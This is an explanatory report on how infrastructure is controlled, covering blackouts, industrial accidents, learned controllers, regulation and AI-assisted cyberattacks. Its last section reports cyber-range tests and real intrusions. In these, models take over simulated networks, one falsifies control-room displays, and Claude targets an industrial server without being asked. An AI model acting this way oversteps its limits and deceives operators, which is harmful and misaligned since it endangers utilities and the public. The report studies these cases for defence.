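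Nobody has settled who was at fault. The investigation had no mandate to assign liability. ENTSO-E's president, Damian Cortinas, called the event "a perfect storm of multiple factors", according to Euronews (2026). Red Eléctrica says it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). Spain's markets regulator opened cases against Red Eléctrica and large power companies in April 2026, and they were still pending in August.

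Spain has changed its rules so that renewable plants can control voltage and earn money for it. *An uncomfortable truth* (pv magazine, 2026) cites the chair of Red Eléctrica's parent company as saying that by May 2026, plants totaling 14.5 GW, including 6 GW of renewables, were offering to follow voltage instructions in real time. The rule change probably does more to prevent another blackout than any new control-room software, because the equipment can respond without waiting for an operator.

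### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The blackout that hit about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario in 2003 developed much more slowly. At about 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working. According to BTW Media's account of the official chronology, the grid stayed within its limits until shortly before 3:05 p.m., when a 345-kV line failed after touching a tree. Two more lines sagged into trees at 3:32 and 3:41. Just before 4:06, a fourth line, Sammis–Star, disconnected. The failure then spread across the north-east in about seven minutes.

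FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing was wrong. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed, and they restarted one, but they didn't check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The regional coordinator might have caught the problem with its own software, which estimated the state of the grid every few minutes. But an analyst had turned off the automatic updates to fix a fault, then forgotten to turn them back on.

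Operators also received warnings by telephone. A spokeswoman for the coordinator said its staff had spoken to FirstEnergy at least three times as the trouble grew (Shepard, 2003, *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout*). Without alarms of their own, FirstEnergy's operators struggled to connect such calls with what was happening on their lines.

FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off part of the Cleveland area, about 1,500 MW of demand, according to the official findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. Its operators had 24 minutes between the third line failure and the loss of Sammis–Star, more than enough to give the order. But an operator needs good evidence before deliberately blacking out hundreds of thousands of people, and FirstEnergy's staff didn't have it.

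In Ohio, better information would have helped far more than faster reactions. Even a simple program that checked whether the alarm software was running could have given operators most of an hour to find out what was wrong. North American reliability standards now require transmission operators to have such a monitor. The standards became mandatory only after the blackout, a change that the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) had urged.

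The relay on the Sammis–Star line measured a very high current and a low voltage, as it would during a short circuit. The line was only overloaded, but the relay disconnected it, which shifted its load onto other lines. A better relay setting might have given people a little longer to act.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the body that oversees reliability on the North American grid, blames the blackout on the people and organisations whose decisions allowed the alarm failure and the overgrown trees, rather than on those problems themselves. That is a fair judgment of responsibility, since FirstEnergy should have trimmed the trees. For control, however, the question is whether the operators could have contained the damage, and working alarms would still have given them a chance to do so.

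### Forecasts and assistants

Grid operators have used machine learning for years to forecast demand, wind and sunshine. In 2019, Britain's grid operator and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a learned model had improved day-ahead solar forecasts by a third. The weather forecasts behind these predictions have also improved. In 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one, and reported that the learned model was up to 20% better on some measures.

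A better forecast gives people more time to act, which a faster controller can't do. For example, if a gas plant takes two hours to start, a warning at noon that cloud will cut solar output at 3 p.m. leaves an hour to decide. A warning at 2:30 comes too late to start that plant, however quickly the software produced it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, lists forecasting among the uses of machine learning and also expects it to give operators real-time recommendations.

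Language models are at an earlier stage. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a presentation from the American energy laboratory NLR, notes that even ordinary weather can cause many alarms. An assistant could group a hundred alarms under the one failure that caused them, or find the right emergency procedure. The laboratory, then known as NREL, had proposed eGridGPT, a language model that would test its suggestions in a simulated copy of the grid before an operator decided. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of a more modest tool, which reads equipment outage reports that staff otherwise go through by hand.

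Reading outage reports seems the most promising of these uses, because the work is slow for people and an engineer can check the result against the original text. There is little public evidence yet that such assistants help in a real emergency. An assistant that relied on FirstEnergy's alarm feed in 2003 would have had no alarms to summarise. It would have needed an independent source, such as raw line measurements or the calls from other control rooms.

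Speed is more valuable when software has to check many possible failures. Operators must be able to lose any single line without overloading the rest, so a grid with 1,000 lines needs 1,000 simulations. Checking every pair of lines takes 499,500 simulations. At a tenth of a second each on one computer, that would take about 14 hours, and the answers would be out of date by then. A learned approximation that took a millisecond per pair would finish in just over eight minutes and could send the most worrying cases to the full simulation. It might miss a dangerous pair, so engineers need to measure how often it does.

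### Learned controllers in simulated grids

France's transmission operator, RTE, has run a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Entrants train software to operate a simulated grid, typically in five-minute steps. As demand changes and lines fail, the software can reroute power by choosing among tens of thousands of ways to switch connections inside substations. A run ends early if the grid collapses. The Chinese company Baidu won the 2020 contest with a learned controller that kept the grid running in many situations where doing nothing would have led to a blackout.

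A trial in the Chinese province of Jiangsu came closer to real operation. Diao and colleagues (2020) installed a learned controller in the provincial control centre, where it received data from the live grid every five minutes. It took less than a second to propose ways to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The published results came from calculations on snapshots of the real grid, so they show whether each proposal was good for that moment, but not how the software would perform if it controlled the grid for months and its earlier commands affected later conditions.

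Simulations can leave out much of what happened in the Iberian blackout. The whole collapse took less than 90 seconds, so it could have begun and ended between two of these controllers' decisions. Simulators that calculate a steady state for each step also omit oscillations like those at 12:03 and 12:19. A more detailed simulator could include them, but it would still need the actual relay settings, which in Spain often differed from the official ones.

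A utility can run a learned controller in parallel with its operators, recording what it would have done without letting it act. This is safe, but emergencies are too rare for it to prove much. To be 95% confident that a controller fails in fewer than one emergency in a hundred, engineers would need to see it handle about 300 emergencies without a failure. On a grid with two emergencies a year, that would take 150 years. Utilities could pool their records to shorten this, although success on one grid may not carry over to another with different lines and power stations.

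### Batteries and the rules they follow

Batteries already control frequency on live grids without a person approving each action. A battery typically follows a fixed curve that sets how much power to supply for each drop in frequency. The 100-MW Hornsdale battery in South Australia, which opened in 2017, could respond within a fraction of a second, whereas turbines usually take several seconds to raise their output. The battery's speed comes from its electronics and a simple rule. Companies use machine learning mainly to decide when to charge batteries and sell power, and they have minutes or hours to make those decisions.

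Hornsdale also shows why fast devices need testing. For about four months in 2019, the battery couldn't deliver all the emergency response that its owner was paid to keep available. The grid operator raised the problem after a coal plant failed in Queensland and the battery supplied less power than expected. In 2022, an Australian court fined the owner A$900,000.

Batteries and solar plants that respond to prices could create a newer problem. Solar plants may cut their output abruptly when prices turn negative, according to Enlit's account of the Iberian findings. If thousands of AI trading programs react to the same price within a second, they could cause a larger swing than human traders, who take ten minutes and don't all agree. ENTSO-E's investigators recommend smoothing such changes. On a 30-GW grid, spreading a 3-GW reduction over ten minutes is safer because output then changes by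 only 5 MW a second, which other plants can follow.

### What grid bodies say about AI

Most of the organisations involved want AI to advise people rather than replace them. ERCOT says its decision-support systems help operators make faster, better-informed decisions. *An Electric Grid That Thinks Ahead* (2024), from PNNL, another American national laboratory, also calls for keeping human expertise in the loop. The International Society of Automation (2025) argues for "bright-line criteria" to determine which uses of AI are acceptable in industrial control, and for treating generative AI separately from older machine learning. That distinction makes sense for grids because a chatbot with access to circuit breakers carries very different risks from a demand forecast.

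ENTSO-E's recommendations after the Iberian blackout focus on conventional engineering. According to Power Magazine's summary, they include automatic reactors, renewable plants that respond to voltage, checks on relay settings, and more high-resolution sensors to detect oscillations. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the technology for these solutions as ready to deploy. AI might later help interpret the extra measurements, but Spain did not need it for fixes such as correcting relay settings.

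North American rules are hard to apply to software that keeps learning. NERC's cybersecurity standards require utilities to record and approve changes to important control systems. Those standards weren't written with self-learning or frequently updated AI in mind, according to HSI's *AI in the Control Room*. HSI sells training to utilities, so it gains from their worries about compliance, but the difficulty is real. If a utility retrains a model every night, someone has to decide whether each new version needs testing and approval. Testing every version would slow updates, but without testing, a bad update could reach the control room overnight, and operators might not find out until the grid was already in trouble.

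## Controlling water, gas and chemical plants

A water company can store hours of supply in a reservoir, so it usually has far longer to correct a mistake than a grid operator does. Operators at a chemical plant may have hours to deal with some faults but only seconds for others. Engineers therefore build these plants with several layers of control, so that a later layer can prevent an accident when an earlier one fails.

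Take a heated tank that has to stay at 80°C. A basic controller measures the temperature and adjusts the steam valve, usually by the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) method. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control equipment, traces this method to a proposal by Nicolas Minorsky in 1922. The controller calculates

*u* = *K*<sub>p</sub> · *e* + *K*<sub>i</sub> · ∫*e* d*t* + *K*<sub>d</sub> · d*e*/d*t*

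where *u* is the valve setting, *e* is the gap between the target and the measured temperature, and the three *K*s are numbers that an engineer tunes. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to a gap that has lasted for some time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing.

An optimiser adjusts the basic controllers' targets, for example to save steam on a warm afternoon. It chooses these targets by using a model of the plant to predict how the process will respond. Operators watch the results, deal with alarms, and manually adjust any valves that the software controls badly.

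If the temperature or pressure still passes a limit, a safety instrumented system shuts off the steam. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, so a fault in the ordinary controls shouldn't disable it. The last layer is a relief valve, which a spring holds shut until the pressure in the tank is high enough to push it open. The valve works without electricity, software or anyone's approval.

If the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100, they should fail together only one time in 10,000. That calculation assumes that no single event can disable both.

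### How long a plant can wait

A safety system must finish its work within the process safety time, which runs from the first failure to the accident it would cause. Suppose the pumps that fill a 10,000 m³ reservoir stop while customers are drawing 500 m³ an hour. The reservoir holds about 20 hours of supply, or 10 if demand doubles. An operator who takes four hours to notice still has 16 hours to fix the pumps or find another source of water. If software instantly made a decision that would otherwise take ten minutes, it would save less than 1% of the 20 hours.

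A runaway chemical reaction leaves operators much less time to respond, because heat speeds up the reaction and the reaction produces more heat. As a rule of thumb, many reactions double in speed with every 10°C rise. If a reactor loses its cooling and at first warms by 1°C a minute, it takes about 7 minutes to warm by 10°C and 14 minutes to warm by 50°C. The last 10 of those 50 degrees take only 27 seconds. If it starts warming at 5°C a minute, the whole 50-degree rise takes under 3 minutes.

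An operator who waits until the temperature looks alarming has therefore lost most of the available time. Software can help by detecting the slow early rise. A simple alarm on the rate of warming may be enough, although a learned model might do better if the normal temperature varies from batch to batch. Either way, the response time includes the time the equipment takes to move. If a valve takes 20 seconds to close, the decision to close it has to come at least 20 seconds before the danger point.

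### A dose of lye in Oldsmar

Oldsmar, a small city in Florida, reported an apparent attack on its waterworks in February 2021. According to *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar's Water Treatment Plant* (Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, 2021), someone connected remotely to the plant's computers at 8 a.m. This caused no concern because supervisors often did the same. At 1:30 p.m., an operator saw a remote user open the controls for sodium hydroxide, or lye, which reduces the water's acidity. The user raised the dose from 100 parts per million to 11,100, according to the Miami Herald, and the operator immediately changed it back.

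The sheriff told reporters that the treated water would have taken more than a day to enter the supply. The mayor added that other checks would have detected the change in acidity. If they were right, the operator had over 24 hours to respond and needed only moments, so a faster controller would not have changed the outcome.

There may not have been an attacker. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, later called the incident a "non-event" and said the employee who reported it had probably caused it. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) reports that the FBI did not find evidence of a cyberattack. CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* includes a more cautious statement from the FBI, which said only that it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. The sheriff's office told CyberScoop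 that its case was still open.

Water-ISAC, an information-sharing group for water companies, had suggested early on that someone might have meant to enter 110 or 111 but failed to delete the old zeros. That would produce 11,000 or 11,100, the two figures that appeared in the press. The match makes a typing error plausible but doesn't prove there was one.

The dosing equipment could have a simple upper limit and reject any value above, say, 200 parts per million. This would block an excessive dose whether the command resulted from a typing error, an attack or a fault in an AI controller.

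### The gas explosions in Merrimack Valley

On 13 September 2018, fires and explosions in three Massachusetts communities killed one person, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019), traces the disaster to the replacement of an old gas main.

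The local pipes carried gas at about 0.5 pounds per square inch (psi), low enough for stoves and boilers to use directly. Fourteen stations reduced the pressure to that level from about 75 psi. Each station had two regulators in series, so the second could take over if the first failed. Each regulator measured the downstream pressure through a small pipe called a sensing line.

A crew was replacing a cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, half a mile away, the sensing lines of both regulators still measured pressure in the iron main. When the crew cut that main off, the pressure inside it fell. Both regulators worked as designed and opened fully to raise it again, but the gas flowed into the new main, where the pressure had been normal.

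| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:57 p.m. | The monitoring system records a sudden rise in pressure |
| 4:04–4:05 | High-pressure alarms arrive from two places |
| 4:06 | The controller, in Columbus, Ohio, calls a technician in Massachusetts |
| 4:11 | The fire department in Lawrence learns of the emergency |
| 4:16 | The technician reports smoke and explosions |
| 4:30 | A technician at Winthrop Avenue hears gas rushing through the regulators, turns them down and isolates them |
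| 7:24 | Crews finish closing the valves that shut down the whole low-pressure system |

The controller called for help two minutes after the first alarm but could do little else, because the SCADA system could monitor pressures but not move valves. If software had recognised the problem at 3:57 and called the technician at once, and everything else had taken as long as it did, the station would have been isolated at 4:21, ten minutes after the fire department's first notification. Remote-controlled or automatic shutoff valves would have saved far more time.

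Even an automatic valve would have stayed open if its sensing line had led to the iron main, because the pressure there was falling. The NTSB describes this as a common mode failure, in which one event defeats protections that are supposed to back each other up. It found a nearly identical accident in El Paso in 1977 and called for protection that no single mistake could disable. Two years after the fires, the US pipeline regulator published a notice in the Federal Register, *Pipeline Safety* (2020), on the danger in low-pressure systems.

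Better records might have prevented the accident. The engineer who planned the work relied mostly on digital maps, which didn't show sensing lines. The company had that information on paper at its Lawrence office, and at least one employee knew the lines had to be moved, but nobody included that step in the work order. NiSource, the gas company's owner, has since added the sensing lines at 2,072 regulator runs to its maps. The rebuilt local network has a regulator at each customer's meter, so one failure in the mains is much less likely to affect thousands of homes.

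### A learned controller at a chemical plant

Since 2022, a controller trained by Yokogawa has run two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The plant separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. It does this in a distillation column, a tall vessel in which heat drives off one substance before another. The liquid in the column has to stay near a set level, or product quality may suffer. Rain and snow can cool the equipment suddenly. PID controllers and the plant's optimiser had not handled this well, so operators had adjusted the valves by hand, day and night.

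The learned controller uses process readings, including the liquid level, to set how far each valve opens. It aims to keep the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible in place of fresh steam. Yokogawa developed the method with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually favours those that score well.

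Random experiments on a real column would be dangerous, so the software practised on a simulated one that engineers built from the plant's design data. The engineers then checked its decisions against records of past operation, including periods when something went wrong. Next, the software received live readings and suggested valve settings, which operators entered by hand. It controlled the valves directly only after veteran operators were satisfied. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and staff planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned.

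The first trial of direct control ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Yokogawa, the controller needed essentially no human intervention, and everything the plant made under its control was good enough to sell. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a manager recalls that operators phoned during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Those calls are hard to reconcile with Yokogawa's listing of "explainable operation" among the controller's benefits.

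A revised version of the controller took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it after a year of use. The controller keeps the liquid within 5% of the target level, and staff hope to reach 2%. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry*, Yokogawa executive Hiroshi Tanoguchi says the controller worked even though outside temperatures varied by about 40°C between summer and winter, and that it cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by about 40%.

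All these results come from Yokogawa and its customer. Their accounts don't give the steam use before and after, or the weather and production in the periods compared, so an outsider can't tell how much of the 40% is due to the AI. The AI's long service is better evidence, because a company is unlikely to keep using a controller that regularly spoils its product.

Speed probably explains little of the improvement. Yokogawa's method can make a decision every hundredth of a second, but the liquid and heat in a large column respond much more slowly. The plant's staff say that one person can't work both valves at once, which is a more convincing explanation. The controller can adjust them together and doesn't get tired.

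One of the staff put its reliability at "100%", but a short trial can't establish that. Even 840 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the controller fails less often than once every 280 hours. International standards require even the lowest grade of continuously operating safety function to have less than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The controller doesn't have to meet this standard as long as a separate safety system does. The staff seem to have reasoned the same way when they said they weren't worried because the plant had safety equipment and they could return to ordinary control.

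### Limits outside the learned system

Google used a similar separation when it let AI control the cooling of some data centres in 2018. An earlier version had only made recommendations, and operators complained that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the newer version took over that work.

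Every five minutes, the system sent readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks running in Google's cloud. The networks predicted how much energy different combinations of actions would use. The software discarded actions with uncertain predictions and chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety limits. The data centre's own control system checked the commands against a second set of limits before any equipment moved. If the AI broke a limit, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time.

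The local check didn't depend on what the networks had learned, so even a badly trained network could not have applied a setting outside the local limits. However, a check like this can't catch a poor decision within the limits, and it can fail if it relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI. Google also gave up some savings by keeping the AI within a narrow operating range. By the company's own measure, cooling initially used 12% less energy than before the system started, and about 30% less after nine months.

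Nuclear engineers had reached a similar design in a different way. In *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (Roxey, 2025), Tim Roxey and a working group of equipment suppliers recall plans in the 1990s to replace analogue safety circuits with digital ones. The new software was too large to prove correct, so for some systems whose failure would have extremely serious consequences, engineers surrounded the digital equipment with a simpler logic device that they could test completely. An AI controller is even harder to prove correct, so the case for such a device is stronger.

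### Gas and water since 2025

In late 2025, Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco announced that several of these learned controllers were working together at the Fadhili gas plant, a much larger site than Yokkaichi. The controllers help run a process that removes acidic gases, such as hydrogen sulphide, from natural gas by washing it with a liquid called amine. The companies reported using 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. As at Yokkaichi, these figures come from the companies themselves and measure savings rather than faster responses to emergencies.

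Water companies have mostly used machine-learning models to give warnings. By 2025, several in England were using them to predict how high the water in a sewer should be, given the recent rain. If a sensor shows a higher level, there may be a blockage, and a crew can clear it before sewage escapes. The companies say they have found many blockages this way, but there is little independent evidence on how many the models miss or how often crews find nothing. A false alarm only sends a crew on a wasted journey, so a sewer is a sensible place to try such a model.

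### The December 2025 guidance

In guidance published in December 2025, CISA and agencies from six other countries give examples of small predictive models running near the equipment, in local controllers and supervisory systems, where they can detect anomalies or predict when a machine will need repair. According to the guidance, language models typically belong in the business network, where they may work on data copied from the plant. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial plants, because they can give false answers that sound plausible.

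The agencies are less strict about other kinds of AI. They advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. But if AI is too slow, adding a person makes the system slower still, so a process with a deadline of seconds needs a conventional automatic controller instead. The agencies allow for this by recommending thresholds at which a plant returns to control without AI. They also warn that if AI acts directly on the controls, a problem can escalate before operators notice, and that operators may lose the skills they need when the AI fails.

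The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A model that receives only copies of pressure readings can still warn of a failing pump, but it can't open a valve. This limit matters little when the warning comes days ahead. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants software to predict generator failures 30 days in advance and cut downtime by 25%.

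The agencies also want companies to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults, which is as important for rare breakdowns as it is for missile warnings. If a generator fails once in ten years, a monthly check that catches 90% of failures and raises a false alarm in 2% of the other months will produce nearly three false alarms for every real one. That may be acceptable if each alarm leads to an inspection, but not if it shuts down the plant.

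Roxey and the suppliers want a firmer rule for generative AI. They would not let it control high-consequence systems by itself, and would have a human "command broker" make the final decision on each action. They argue that generative AI can give different outputs for the same input, whereas machine learning can be deterministic. Their paper is not an official position of the International Society of Automation.

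How well engineers can test an AI controller, and what stops it when it is wrong, are better grounds for restricting it than whether its output is random. Engineers can turn off much of the randomness in a language model, and a repeatable controller can still make a terrible decision in a situation its training didn't cover.

CISA and its partners describe their advice as voluntary and have no power to enforce it. They admit that current technical standards for AI mostly suit office computing, and that it is an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

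### European rules on infrastructure

The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage their risks, test their accuracy and robustness, and design them to keep logs and let a person oversee and stop them. Companies that use these systems must assign trained people to oversee them.

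These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for the infrastructure systems on this list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under certain other EU safety laws.

Chemical plants are not on the infrastructure list, so the Yokkaichi controller would not be high-risk under that heading if it ran in Europe. AI in a chemical plant could still come under the product rules, for example as a safety component of pressure equipment that needs an outside inspection. The EU's Seveso rules also require sites with large amounts of dangerous substances to prevent major accidents, whether or not they use AI. Even so, the AI in a dangerous plant may face fewer specific duties than a program that monitors water pressure.

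It is also unclear how much ordinary control software counts as a safety component. The Act's introductory text describes components that protect infrastructure or people but that the system doesn't need to function, such as water-pressure monitoring. That seems to exclude a program that sets the dose of lye, since a waterworks can't treat water without dosing it. But the Act's formal definition includes any component whose failure endangers health, which would cover the same program. The second, stricter reading makes more sense, because a wrong dose can hurt people whichever program sets it.

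## Cyberattack and defence of infrastructure at machine speed

An operator who mistypes a chemical dose usually makes one mistake and corrects it, but an intruder keeps trying until something works. Software can do this without getting tired, on many parts of a network at once, while keeping a full record of what has failed.

Suppose each attempt to break in has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% after ten attempts and about 95% after 300 (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>). If each attempt also has a 2% chance of setting off an alarm, the intruder gets in before the first alarm only about a third of the time, however fast the attempts are. Speed matters more after the alarm. An intruder making ten attempts a minute can make 300 more if the defender takes half an hour to respond, but at most ten if the defender cuts the connection within a minute. This arithmetic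 assumes that each attempt's outcome is independent of the others. If the network doesn't have the flaw the intruder is looking for, every attempt will fail.

An intruder who keeps good records doesn't have to repeat work, and a different intruder may be able to use those records too. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers observed one AI model save time and money by building on the progress of another model that had attacked the same system. A utility that cleans up only partly after a break-in may make the next one cheaper. Defenders can also keep records, and if their inventory is up to date, they should know better than any intruder what belongs on their network.

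### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attack and defence. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's office network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

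Errors compound over 32 steps, as they do over the 13 steps of an Air Force plan. Without retries, a model that succeeds at 96% of steps would finish 27% of the time, and one that succeeds at 98% would finish 52% of the time. *RangeFactory* (2026), which tested models on 1,148 simulated networks, also found that they were substantially better at the early break-in than at sustaining progress across several machines.

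The first version of Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range. It got stuck in the part that resembles an office network, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. Cooling Tower may be harder, but ten attempts on each are too few to be sure. If the two were equally hard, a gap at least this large would still appear about a quarter of the time.

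The institute then spent five months building a tougher office network, Zero Energy, and expected it to withstand every model released in 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's December announcement, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

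| Simulated network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (office) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones (office) | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| Cooling Tower (industrial) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
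| Zero Energy (hardened office) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy (hardened office) | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy (hardened office) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The first two networks had no security staff or defensive software, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The models also started with access that a real intruder would first have to gain. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but nobody responded to what it detected. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other differences from a real company. AISI had switched off some Windows protections and the models' own safeguards, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block.

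GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete Zero Energy, with a fastest run of 5 hours 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours. A security team that was watching would have hours to notice the models, and the test can't show whether they would have stayed hidden. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, warned against reading the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable team.

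The consulting firm Booz Allen measured a much faster attack on real industrial equipment in its laboratory. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives. In one run, a model went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another route. Booz Allen sells security services and designed the test itself, and the article omits how often the models failed along the way.

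### Intrusions at real utilities

The best-documented AI-assisted intrusion at a utility happened in January 2026 at the water and drainage company serving Monterrey, Mexico. It was part of a campaign that began in December 2025 against several Mexican government organisations. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files, and Dragos, an industrial security company, examined more than 350 of them.

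Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how Claude planned much of the intrusion and wrote and improved the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data. Within hours of the intruder entering the office network, Claude identified a server connected to the plant's monitoring and control system as a valuable target, although it had no instructions to look for industrial systems. Its attempts to get into that server failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the control systems.

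The recovered files are strong evidence of what the AI did, much stronger than a guess based on the intruder's speed. But two security companies did the analysis, and nobody has publicly identified the intruder. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) alerted water companies the day after Dragos published, but it summarises the same findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. Dragos concluded that the AI had introduced no new industrial techniques and had mainly reduced the time and expertise the intruder needed.

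In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in cyberattacks on about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic, which supplies the model and so isn't an independent source, estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work, though Claude's output sometimes included supposedly stolen login details that didn't work. The purpose was espionage, so the case doesn't show that AI can disrupt a chemical plant.

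Cyberattacks have caused physical disruption in 2026, but none has been publicly linked to AI. According to Help Net Security, by October intruders had disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states within six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and had put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. Investigators may have missed traces of AI, or there may have been none.

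### From the network to the machinery

An intruder who can send commands to a plant still has to know which commands would do harm. Language models make general knowledge of pumps and controllers easier to obtain, but some of the knowledge an intruder needs is specific to the site. In Merrimack Valley, the gas company's digital maps left out the sensing lines that later caused the explosions, so an intruder who had stolen those maps wouldn't have known about the lines either.

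The security company Frenos tested ten models on planning attacks against simulated water and power systems. Three leading commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5–92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and Frenos said the study did not show that AI could carry out such attacks without human direction. Frenos has a commercial interest in the subject and didn't name the models.

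Causing an outage takes less knowledge than causing an explosion. An intruder who only wants to stop the water may need to find the pumps but not to understand the chemistry. Booz Allen's test suggests that models can now reach equipment of this kind, although one controller at first rejected a command to stop and a local setting once blocked a motor from starting remotely.

Safety systems can stop a harmful command from causing an accident if they are separate from the networks that attackers can reach. In 2017, intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia through the plant's network. Their tampering triggered a shutdown that left the plant in a safe state, but the connection had given them a chance to disable the safety system.

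People can also take over by hand. In December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to substations, closed the breakers and restored power to most customers within about six hours. A company that has dismissed such crews, or stopped training them, has lost this protection. Operators also need gauges on the equipment itself, because one of the models in Booz Allen's test found a way to falsify what control-room screens showed.

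Physical delay gives some utilities far more time to respond to an attack than others. At Oldsmar, the treated water would have taken more than a day to reach customers. But opening a breaker on a power line cuts the current in a fraction of a second, and if enough lines go out at once, the failure can spread before a crew sets out.

### Automatic defence and its mistakes

The NCSC and AISI argue that defenders can also use AI's speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* summarises their advice, which includes using AI to scan a company's systems for weaknesses, test which ones an intruder could exploit, and improve detection. Industrial networks suit automatic detection because their traffic is repetitive. If a controller has exchanged the same few messages with the same pump for years, a new kind of message stands out.

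*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a program that learned from 14 days of network traffic and uses six counts of data packets to decide whether to restart a live industrial process. Such a program could act within seconds, but it might also restart healthy equipment.

The right threshold depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability that an alarm is real, isolating the equipment makes sense when

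*p* · *L* > (1 − *p*) · *C*

where *L* is the loss from an attack that isolation would prevent and *C* is the cost of isolating healthy equipment. For a factory that would lose $10 million in an attack and $200,000 in a needless shutdown, isolation pays once *p* exceeds about 2%. If a pump supplies a hospital and stopping it would do as much harm as the attack, *p* has to exceed 50%.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. A program that decides once a minute makes 525,600 decisions a year, so even one false alarm in 100,000 would isolate healthy equipment about five times a year. An intruder who learned what triggers the program could also set it off deliberately and use the defence itself to cause an outage.

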